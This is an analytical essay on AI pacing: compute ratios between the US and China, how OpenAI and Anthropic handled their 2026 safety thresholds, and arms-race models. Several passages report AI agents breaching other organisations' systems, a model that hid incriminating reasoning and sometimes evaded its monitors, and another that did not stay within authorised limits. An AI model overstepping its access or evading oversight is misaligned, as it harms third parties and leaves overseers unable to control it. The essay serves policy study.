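The two ratios can both be right because they cover different chips. Parrack's ratio of 9 covers all the AI computing power in each country, including what serves ordinary customers, while IFP's ratio of 16 covers only the leading laboratories. If both are accurate, the leading American laboratories' share of their country's computing power is about 1.8 times (16/9) the leading Chinese laboratories' share of theirs. For example, if the top Chinese laboratories controlled 20% of China's computing power, the American ones would control about 36% of America's. 80,000 Hours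 describes the ratio of 16 as a comparison between the two countries, which has probably added to the confusion.

Older national estimates are close to Parrack's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of AI computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten put the ratio at 10 to 1. A much larger ratio, 50 to 1, is for the AI computing power each country makes. China can use far more than it makes because it buys, rents and smuggles American chips.

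Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. This is harder to reconcile with IFP's sixteenfold lead. For both to hold, the United States would need four or five times as many laboratories of that size as China, so the two estimates probably differ in which Chinese companies they include or how much computing power they attribute to each.

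Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. An American laboratory with 3.5 times a Chinese laboratory's computing power could match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with 29% of that power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57%, which is twice what the Chinese laboratory has, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory.

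His second argument doesn't depend on faster research. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them as workers, soldiers' assistants or cyber defenders. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and China uses half a unit for research. If one American laboratory used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other purposes and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17. If three American laboratories each used half a unit, the ratio would be 15.

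If American research is nearly twice as fast as China's, as Parrack argues, the lead should have been growing, yet it has stayed at around seven months. Either the extra chips add less speed than he thinks, or Chinese laboratories make up the difference by copying American work. If they do, an American laboratory that cut its research computing to China's level would at first improve more slowly than its Chinese rival, which would have the same computing power and also American work to copy. The rival's advantage would shrink as it caught up and had less left to copy.

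### A leader at half speed

A simple illustration with invented speeds brings the two analyses together. Suppose America leads by 6.5 months, both countries normally progress at the same rate, and America then goes at half speed for a year. It makes six months' worth of progress. If China keeps its full speed, it makes 12, and the lead shrinks to:

6.5 + 6 − 12 = 0.5 months

Now suppose that half of China's speed depends on America's. When America slows by 50%, China slows by 25% and makes nine months' worth of progress, so the lead shrinks only to 6.5 + 6 − 9 = 3.5 months. In general, if *d* is the share of China's speed that depends on America's:

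lead after a year = 6.5 − 6 × (1 − *d*)

| Share of China's speed that depends on America's | Lead after one year | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 13 months |
| A quarter | 2 months | About 17 months |
| Half | 3.5 months | 26 months |
| Three quarters | 5 months | 52 months |
| All | 6.5 months | Never |

Even in the top row, America is still ahead after a year at half speed, though barely. Abu Baker's more modest claim, that a slowdown of about a month wouldn't give China the lead, holds in every row. America would keep its lead through a slowdown of several years only in the rows near the bottom of the table.

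ChinaTalk's estimate that drafting has recovered about half of a 13-month lead does not imply that *d* is one half, because the estimate measures China's total gain so far and *d* is about how China's speed would change from now on. Estimating *d* requires knowing how much of each new Chinese model depends on recent American work that older American work could not have replaced. The best evidence would be a natural experiment, such as a comparison of Chinese companies before and after they lost access to Claude's reasoning.

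The lead also depends on how soon an American slowdown affects China, because Chinese companies still have months of American models and methods to absorb when it begins. If China kept its full speed for three months and then became half dependent, it would gain 1.5 months on America in the first quarter and 2.25 over the remaining three quarters. At the end of the year, the lead would be 2.75 months instead of 3.5.

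A regulator can't simply order AI progress to run at half speed. It could halve the computing power for research, and by Parrack's figures progress would then continue at about 70% of its speed. A year at that pace would shorten the lead by at most 3.6 months. IFP's estimate is nearly the same, at 3.25 months for one halving. After the first year, Parrack's figures imply a further loss every year, while IFP's imply that American models settle at a fixed distance behind where they would have been.

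ChinaTalk also considers a policy under which companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each model. If drafting is worth six months and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from models about six months older. The gap between public models might barely change, and the true gap could even grow. Testers would have more time with each model, but this isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before.

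Parrack adds that companies going at full speed progress more slowly than they appear to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. A steadier pace might lose little time if it avoided such setbacks. That depends on how many of them were caused by haste, and a company going at half speed could still have failures that nobody knows how to prevent.

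If Chinese progress does depend on American progress, that also lowers *q*, the chance that a rival builds a dangerous system even if the developer stops. A rival with nothing to copy would take longer to build one, and the two governments might reach an agreement first.

### Chips, theft and surprises

The calculation assumes that China's resources stay the same. Parrack raises the possibility that China pools its computing power while American companies can't. At a ratio of nine to one, all of China's AI chips together would equal 11% of America's, a share that a single large American company might own. Hindustan Times reports that America's tech giants individually have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI put together.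 So pooling would not give China a commanding position, but it could wipe out much of the 3.5-fold advantage of one laboratory over another that Parrack's estimate of faster research depends on. Pooling would also take chips away from China's businesses and army.

Failing export controls are a greater danger. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. China gets the largest share by renting chips in foreign data centres, a practice American rules long allowed. If China quadrupled its supply, the American advantage in computing power would fall from IFP's figure of sixteenfold to fourfold. The lead that computing power alone should produce would fall from 13 months to 6.5, before counting what China gains by following American developers. A slowdown that began with a 6.5-month lead could end with China ahead.

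Enforcing export controls has worked where governments have tried it. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Zhipu AI has delayed models since the United States tightened the rules on renting chips. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project says Chinese-made chips will not fill the gap soon because China's chipmaker SMIC lacks the lithography machines that only one Dutch company can build. It expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. A slowdown therefore makes export controls more important, and a government that slowed frontier development while allowing freer chip sales would have to expect a shorter lead.

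Theft of a model, which Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt also fear, could end the lead overnight, whatever speed America chose. Parrack sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give American laboratories time to improve their security. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and build on it. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a model and gets within two months of the United States, but then progresses more slowly because it has too little computing power. In reality, a stolen model might do a great deal of damage before a shortage of chips held the thief back, particularly if the model was good at hacking.

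China is unlikely to be further ahead than its public models suggest, though this can't be ruled out. A secret project would need a large share of a limited stock of chips, Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release good models quickly, and the hidden models known to exist are American. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, considers the other hidden strengths that people attribute to China and concludes that none would matter much during a slowdown. She points out that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

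Recursive self-improvement is the hardest objection to answer with a calculation in months. Suppose AI triples the speed of research once a model passes a certain level. If China reaches that level 6.5 months after the United States, the United States will by then have made 19.5 months of progress at the old rate. If a slowdown has cut the lead to half a month, the United States will have made only 1.5 months' worth, and if China gets there first, China will have the advantage. The harm to the US position would then depend on when the slowdown happened as well as how long it lasted, and would be greatest in the last months before research sped up.

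Parrack replies that computing power will matter more as AI takes over research, because every additional AI researcher needs chips to run on. In his figures, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a country with a ninth of the computing power would do research at a third of the speed. A leader that used its automated researchers only internally would also leave followers less to copy. But Greenblatt thinks automated research might be only moderately slower with a fifth or a tenth of the chips, which would help a Chinese follower too. If Greenblatt is right, being first to automate research could matter more than having nine times the computing power, and Parrack's case that the leader can slow down without losing its lead is strongest well before research is automated.

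### Smaller leads at home

The leads between American companies are shorter, and the leader changes more often. In Epoch's scores for 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 149.9 on 24 November. Measured by when each company first reached this level, Anthropic was about three and a half months behind. But OpenAI's best score had hardly changed in the meantime, so by Epoch's rule Anthropic had caught up. Google had taken the lead six days earlier, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0.

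A company with such a short lead soon loses it if it slows down alone. If it worked at half speed while its rivals continued at full speed, it would lose a one-month lead in two months and a three-month lead in six. Anthropic's delay of about six weeks to its next training run is longer than the entire lead CA23 expected the company to have, although other research can continue during the delay.

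If one American company slows down, the country loses much less than the company does. Suppose the leading company is one month ahead of the next American company and 6.5 months ahead of China. If it stopped altogether, the national lead would fall to 5.5 months and stay there for as long as the second company kept up its pace. Most of the lost sales would probably go to American competitors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and ChinaTalk doubts that customers who left a slower American company would necessarily choose a Chinese one.

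Abu Baker therefore thinks a slowdown could begin without China, if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on it. The main difficulty would be the American companies outside the agreement. Meta's best model, like theirs, ranks above every Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware. If Meta were two months behind the other three and refused to slow, it could take the lead within four months of their going to half speed. The American lead over China would shrink by at most two months.

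## What developers did at the thresholds they had named

A company whose rivals are a month or two behind has a strong commercial reason to continue as before when it reaches a threshold at which it had promised to act differently. OpenAI reached such a threshold in August 2026, when tests of an unreleased model called Astra pointed to the highest danger level in its safety framework. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. These cases are the best evidence so far on the conduct condition, which requires a developer to change its behavior once it reaches the threshold it has named.

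### OpenAI's promises about the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a Critical level for cybersecurity long before any model was near it. A model would reach that level if it could find unknown flaws "across all software projects" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction.

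OpenAI committed to scoring each model's risk with and without safeguards. It could keep developing a model only if the score with safeguards was High or lower, and could release it only if that score was Medium or lower. A model that scored Critical without safeguards therefore needed safeguards that lowered its score to High for further training and to Medium for release. OpenAI had to have the safeguards for further training in place by the time the model reached Critical.

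The 2023 document also describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI forecasts that a new model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training ends. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are ready. If it can find a qualified outside auditor, the auditor confirms that the safeguards work before OpenAI takes the model past the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed both the definition of Critical and the response to it. A model now had to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of in all software, so it would count as Critical sooner. The response became less definite, because OpenAI dropped the required scores and promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed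 out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the level.

Some readers had expected a much stricter response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, took Critical to mean that a developer should not train the model further and should ideally return to an earlier version or even delete it.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

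On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release, and reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

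OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. In expert tests, Astra had built working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

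| | Promised in 2023 | Promised in 2025 | Done in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further development | Safeguards in place by the time a model reaches Critical, lowering its risk to High | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI paused work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest |
| Release | Safeguards lower the risk to Medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | General release, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
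| Outside check | Independent audits, including one before development continues in the imagined case | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Outside testers attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI decided whether they were sufficient |

OpenAI can argue that it followed its 2025 framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. It wrote new requirements and stopped the work that did not meet them. But it wrote them in the weeks around the first Astra results, when it already had a commercial model waiting, and it alone judged them adequate. It also seems not to have updated the framework first, as it had expected to. On 18 August it was still planning a revision, and on 1 September it applied the 2025 definition without mentioning a new version.

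The 2023 text, which no longer bound OpenAI after the revision, would have required the safeguards before Astra became Critical. OpenAI discovered Astra's abilities in a few days of testing, without the six months' notice it had once imagined, and strengthened its safeguards afterwards. It did not publish a score that would let outsiders judge whether the released model met the old limit of Medium.

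The new safeguards measurably improved on the old ones. In tests with known ways of tricking a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters for requests the model did not refuse. It also built a test that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

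However, Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from such staged tests, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. Less than three months later, OpenAI proposed monitorability as the first common limit for the industry.

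### What the restraint cost and who checked it

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. With the same computing power, the company could then do only 100/120, or about 83%, as much of that work. If all its research were affected this way, and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures imply, progress would be about 9% slower. Over a year, the company would lose roughly a month of progress, more than the two-week pause. The true loss is probably smaller because OpenAI doesn't use all its computing power for monitored work.

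Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Outsiders had a limited part in the decisions. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay and promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's abilities. In its account of the restart on 28 August, OpenAI named no outside body that had confirmed the new requirements were sufficient.

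OpenAI also planned from the start to release the model. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that when the first results came out, Altman said OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available because it did not want to keep powerful models to "a chosen few". The threshold changed the date and terms of the release, and it led OpenAI to spend time and computing power on protection that it might otherwise have put off. These were real changes in conduct, but much smaller than the 2023 promise seemed to require.

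### Harm below the stopping threshold

OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at the Critical level, where it had promised to halt development, and Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The agents that carried out the breach in July were therefore below that level. This is direct evidence against assuming that a model is safe to build and test because it has not reached a company's stopping threshold.

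The threshold failed, and so did OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the breach. Its internal monitoring did not cover every training and test run in which models could use tools. A lower threshold might not have helped if OpenAI had again applied the resulting safeguards only to released products. By 18 November, OpenAI had published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes protections for research and internal use as well as release.

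### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that ARC Evals, now called METR, helped write the policy. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 without having announced a training pause under it, so outsiders did not learn how the company would have applied it in a difficult case.

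Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The two positions are consistent, since a coordinated pause would not let a less careful rival take the lead.

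Critics can answer that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it knew then about the danger of pausing alone. They can add that a promise that lapses when a competitor is close gives little protection in a close race. Häggström rejects the reasoning itself and wants Anthropic to stop whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic could reply that the race had become closer and the required safeguards harder to build alone. That may be true, but it would mean that competition led the company to weaken its commitment. Its argument also depends on what its rivals do. In August, OpenAI, the best-known rival, was pausing some of its training and adding safeguards, so that month it was not a good example of a competitor rushing ahead without protection, though other developers could have been.

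It is unclear whether withdrawing the promise changed what Anthropic did next. A few days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said that a pause was unnecessary if the company followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic could have said the same under its old policy, which required a pause only when safeguards fell short. Later in the year it slowed down, although no rule required it to.

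### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have reached its "research intern" goal, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people directing the work. OpenAI kept March 2028 as the target date for its next goal, the automated AI researcher.

OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements, and in October its agents still could not finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. That result is compatible with the announcement, since a human intern also needs help, but whether the agents meet the definition depends heavily on how much supervision it allows.

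OpenAI had not promised to slow down when it reached this goal, so it broke no promise by continuing. It also did not move the target afterwards, because the intern was a planned step towards the researcher. But this also means the intern was never a stopping point for scaling. A developer with such a sequence of goals can meet one and cite the next as its reason to continue.

The 2028 goal is also close to one of OpenAI's own stopping thresholds. The 2025 framework counts a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as an early sign of Critical ability in AI self-improvement. A model would also be Critical if it sped up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. If the automated researcher meets either description, OpenAI will have set a date for a capability that should make it halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can keep both commitments if the safeguards are ready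 by then, but so far it has not set a date for them.

### Sorting the pauses by their trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in other ways during 2026. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It announced this after finding that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

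In September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after further incidents with its agents. Press accounts disagree about which incident led to the pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

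| Trigger | Slowdown | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new security requirements | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Threshold | OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cyber functions | From release on 3 September |
| Threshold and incident | OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Incident | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
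| Incident | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Incident | OpenAI pauses most work with its strongest models | From late September |
| Precaution | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release dropped |
| Precaution | Anthropic delays pre-training its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Precaution | Anthropic waits before using each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days |

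It is not always easy to tell whether the threshold or the breach prompted a given measure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new measures were more than a reaction to the breach. But it also reports Altman saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company's September account likewise placed the two-week pause after the breach. The clearest effects of the threshold alone are the restrictions on Astra work from 7 August and the limits on Astra's release.

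A named capability level clearly caused only two of the nine slowdowns, at one company and in one field. Incidents caused wider stops. The September pause covered most work with OpenAI's strongest models, while Astra work could continue under the August threshold wherever it met the new requirements. This is a poor sign for thresholds, which are supposed to make developers act before anything goes wrong. A company responding to an incident acts only after its model has misbehaved, and the first serious incident with a sufficiently capable model might be impossible to contain.

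The shelved release is also hard to reconcile with a policy based on capability alone. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of how it behaved, though the same behaviour in a weaker model would have caused less concern. This is a reason to prefer rules that consider both what a model can do and how reliably it stays within its limits. OpenAI had moved toward such rules in its 2023 framework by asking for dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start dangerous tasks on its own.

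Anthropic's November measures were entirely voluntary. Amodei said in a statement quoted by Reuters in *The Straits Times* that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pre-training delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the time was useful. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

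Amodei says that even a 14-day wait is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic's wait ends on a set date. In OpenAI's August pause, researchers had to stop their work until they met the new requirements, according to research vice-president Amelia Glaese in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of this approach, arguing that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of imposing a fixed delay.

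She is right that a pause should last as long as the problem does, but an outsider can check a date much more easily than a company's judgement that it has met its own standard. A minimum wait followed by an independent check would combine the advantages of both.

### Investors, customers and staff

Delay is expensive for these companies. If a new model would bring in a hypothetical $20 billion in its first year, a six-week delay would postpone about $2.3 billion of sales, and the company would lose part of that for good if customers signed with a rival. Investors who had paid for data centres would also wait longer for a return. The pressure extends beyond the companies, since Axios reports that a record one-third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends partly on expectations about AI.

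Both leading companies were preparing to go public when they took different positions on pausing in August. Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share. The price briefly fell below that level, but on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, it rose about 8% to $98.85. Other news may have moved the price, so one morning's trading cannot show what investors thought of the measures, but there is no sign that they regarded a six-week delay as a disaster. They might respond very differently to a year's delay.

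Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice. He also thinks the promise of embedded evaluators has suffered in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. Here, commercial interests have limited evaluators' ability to check the companies' restraint, as well as the restraint itself.

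Competition for staff, however, can encourage restraint. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. A company that depends on a few experts may therefore be better off with some restraint than with none.

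### Did competition or new knowledge change the rules?

One interpretation is that developers keep to their thresholds only until doing so becomes too burdensome. Anthropic removed its promise to pause and cited competitors as the reason. When an OpenAI model reached the Critical threshold, the company wrote detailed requirements and released the model within a month. Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait than its chief executive recommends. Axios observed in August that neither company was stopping, even though both were taking precautions.

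On the other reading, companies wrote their first frameworks knowing little about the systems they would later have, and improved the frameworks as they learned. OpenAI said in 2023 that its levels were speculative and that it would refine them. Its 2025 definition made cyber abilities count as Critical earlier, and a company that only wanted to avoid its own rules would not have made that change. In 2026 it extended monitoring to work it had not covered before, even though this used scarce computing power. It also withheld a finished model from the market.

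Neither competition nor learning alone explains the revisions. Companies did not loosen their rules every time the rules began to matter, nor could they point to new evidence for every change that gave them more freedom. OpenAI tightened its definition and its monitoring, but in 2025 it made its response to a Critical model less specific, before it had any experience of one. Anthropic's February revision is the clearest case for competition, because the company itself gave that reason. The Astra case supports a more moderate conclusion, that a threshold can make a company devote weeks and a noticeable share of its computing power to safety without making it give up the model.

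The pauses whose length is known lasted between two weeks and about two months, short enough that a leading company can often keep its place or soon regain it. Freedman expects the length and strength of future efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Neither company has yet had to keep a promise to stop while a rival overtook it and the safeguards were still months away.

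## What arms-race reasoning shows

Political scientists and economists often study rivals who would both like to hold back but who each fear being overtaken. Officials who speak of an AI race borrow from that work and from the history of nuclear weapons. The theory explains why a lead threshold tends to be self-defeating, and in some historical cases countries kept building weapons after a stated gap had closed, or when it had never existed.

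### Why two sides cannot both be ahead

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes to feel safe make the other side less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain wanted a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany therefore had reason to build warships whatever Britain intended, and Britain saw those ships as a threat.

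"Stay ahead" is an especially bad goal in this situation because a lead is relative. The United States and China can't both be ahead, however much they build. Suppose each wants to be 10 units ahead. Whenever one gets there, the other has to add 20 to take the same lead, and then the first has to add 20 to restore its own.

Two sides can both be safe, however, if each wants only to withstand an attack and defence is cheaper than offence. Suppose 50 units of defence cancel out 100 units of offence. If one side adds 100 units, the other can respond with 50, the first with 25, and so on. Each addition is half the last, so the total approaches 200 units. Jervis adds that the dilemma eases further when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then arm without alarming its neighbours.

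AI fits this second condition poorly because the same model can be used for attack or defence, which makes it hard to infer a rival's intentions from its models. The first condition is more promising, at least in cybersecurity, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have fixed everywhere.

Jervis also separates the prisoner's dilemma, in which Axios places the AI laboratories, from the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together. In a stag hunt, each side does best when everyone cooperates, and defects only if it fears that someone else will. Two laboratory leaders have stated preferences that fit a stag hunt. In January 2026 Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing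 to Ruin*. If both men meant it, their companies lack assurance that the others would pause too.

People can also miss the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built railways there, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither built, much as some defences of scaling leave out a joint slowdown.

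Leaders can also make the opposite mistake of treating an aggressor as a frightened neighbour, as Jervis thinks British leaders did with Hitler. The security dilemma therefore doesn't prove that China would hold back if America did. But it does mean that Chinese scaling is poor evidence of a plan to dominate, since China would also scale if it only feared the United States.

### A race in which safety costs speed

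Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the pressure to cut corners into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

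Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They find that when both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 0.9, and the enmity is 0.5, then A leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

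A cannot be more careful without B overtaking it. When A's safety is 0.6, B can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which gives it at most a 30% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of at most 0.3. Letting A win gives B a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which also has an expected value of 0.3, so B gains nothing by racing. If A raised its safety to 0.8, B could win with a safety just under 0.5. Racing would then be worth almost 0.5 to B, compared with 0.4 for letting A win, so B would race.

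If enmity rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although neither team's capability changes. B now gets nothing from A's success and will take almost any risk to prevent it.

In the model, A takes every precaution once its lead is as large as the enmity between the rivals. In practice, that lead would be hard to quantify, because it depends on how much the rivals hate to lose and nobody knows how to convert the model's units into months.

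To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the results are:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ* / (2*e*) | 1 − *µ* / (2*e*), or 0 if *µ* is at least 2*e* |
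| Only their own, *x* | *x* / (1 + *e*) | 1 − 2*µ* / (3(1 + *e*)) if *µ* is below 1 + *e*; otherwise (1 + *e*)² / (3*µ*²) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by *Δ* | *Δ* / *e* | *e* / *µ* − *e*² / (3*µ*²), if *µ* is at least *e* |

Putting in numbers shows how enmity and knowledge interact:

| *µ* | Enmity | Nobody's known | Only own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
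| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, or leaves it at zero. Adding competitors tends to raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, the third row becomes 60%, 67% and 67%.

Ignorance is safest because a team that has no idea where it stands gains little by taking risks. Knowing the rival's capability can be worse than knowing only one's own, because a strong team cuts its safety sharply if it learns that its rival is close, but has little room to raise it if the rival is far behind. In the third row, a team with a capability of 1.9 knows that it is near the top of the range, so it chooses a safety of 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of disaster. If it learns that its rival has 1.8, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it learns instead that the rival has only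 0.5, it raises its safety to 1, which removes only the 5% risk.

### Luck, small leads and wide gaps

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If the two sides' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the enmity. *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A side that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 50.

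Races generally become more dangerous as small leads become more decisive (a higher *m*), because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Luck also changes the effect of information. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, those who are close cut corners on safety, while those who are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger unless small leads are highly decisive. In their main illustration, with strong enmity between rivals, open information is safer until *m* reaches about 6.

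This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's claim that being months behind could mean being left behind for good. In the model's terms, he is describing a race with a very high *m*, where a narrow leader has the least room for precautions. Someone who believes the claim has a strong reason to want the lead, but also a strong reason to expect that nobody will use it for safety.

A wider lead isn't always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, pursues a risky technology only if it catches up. But between bitter rivals, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of Stafford's work. A country that sees defeat as intolerable may gamble because it is far behind.

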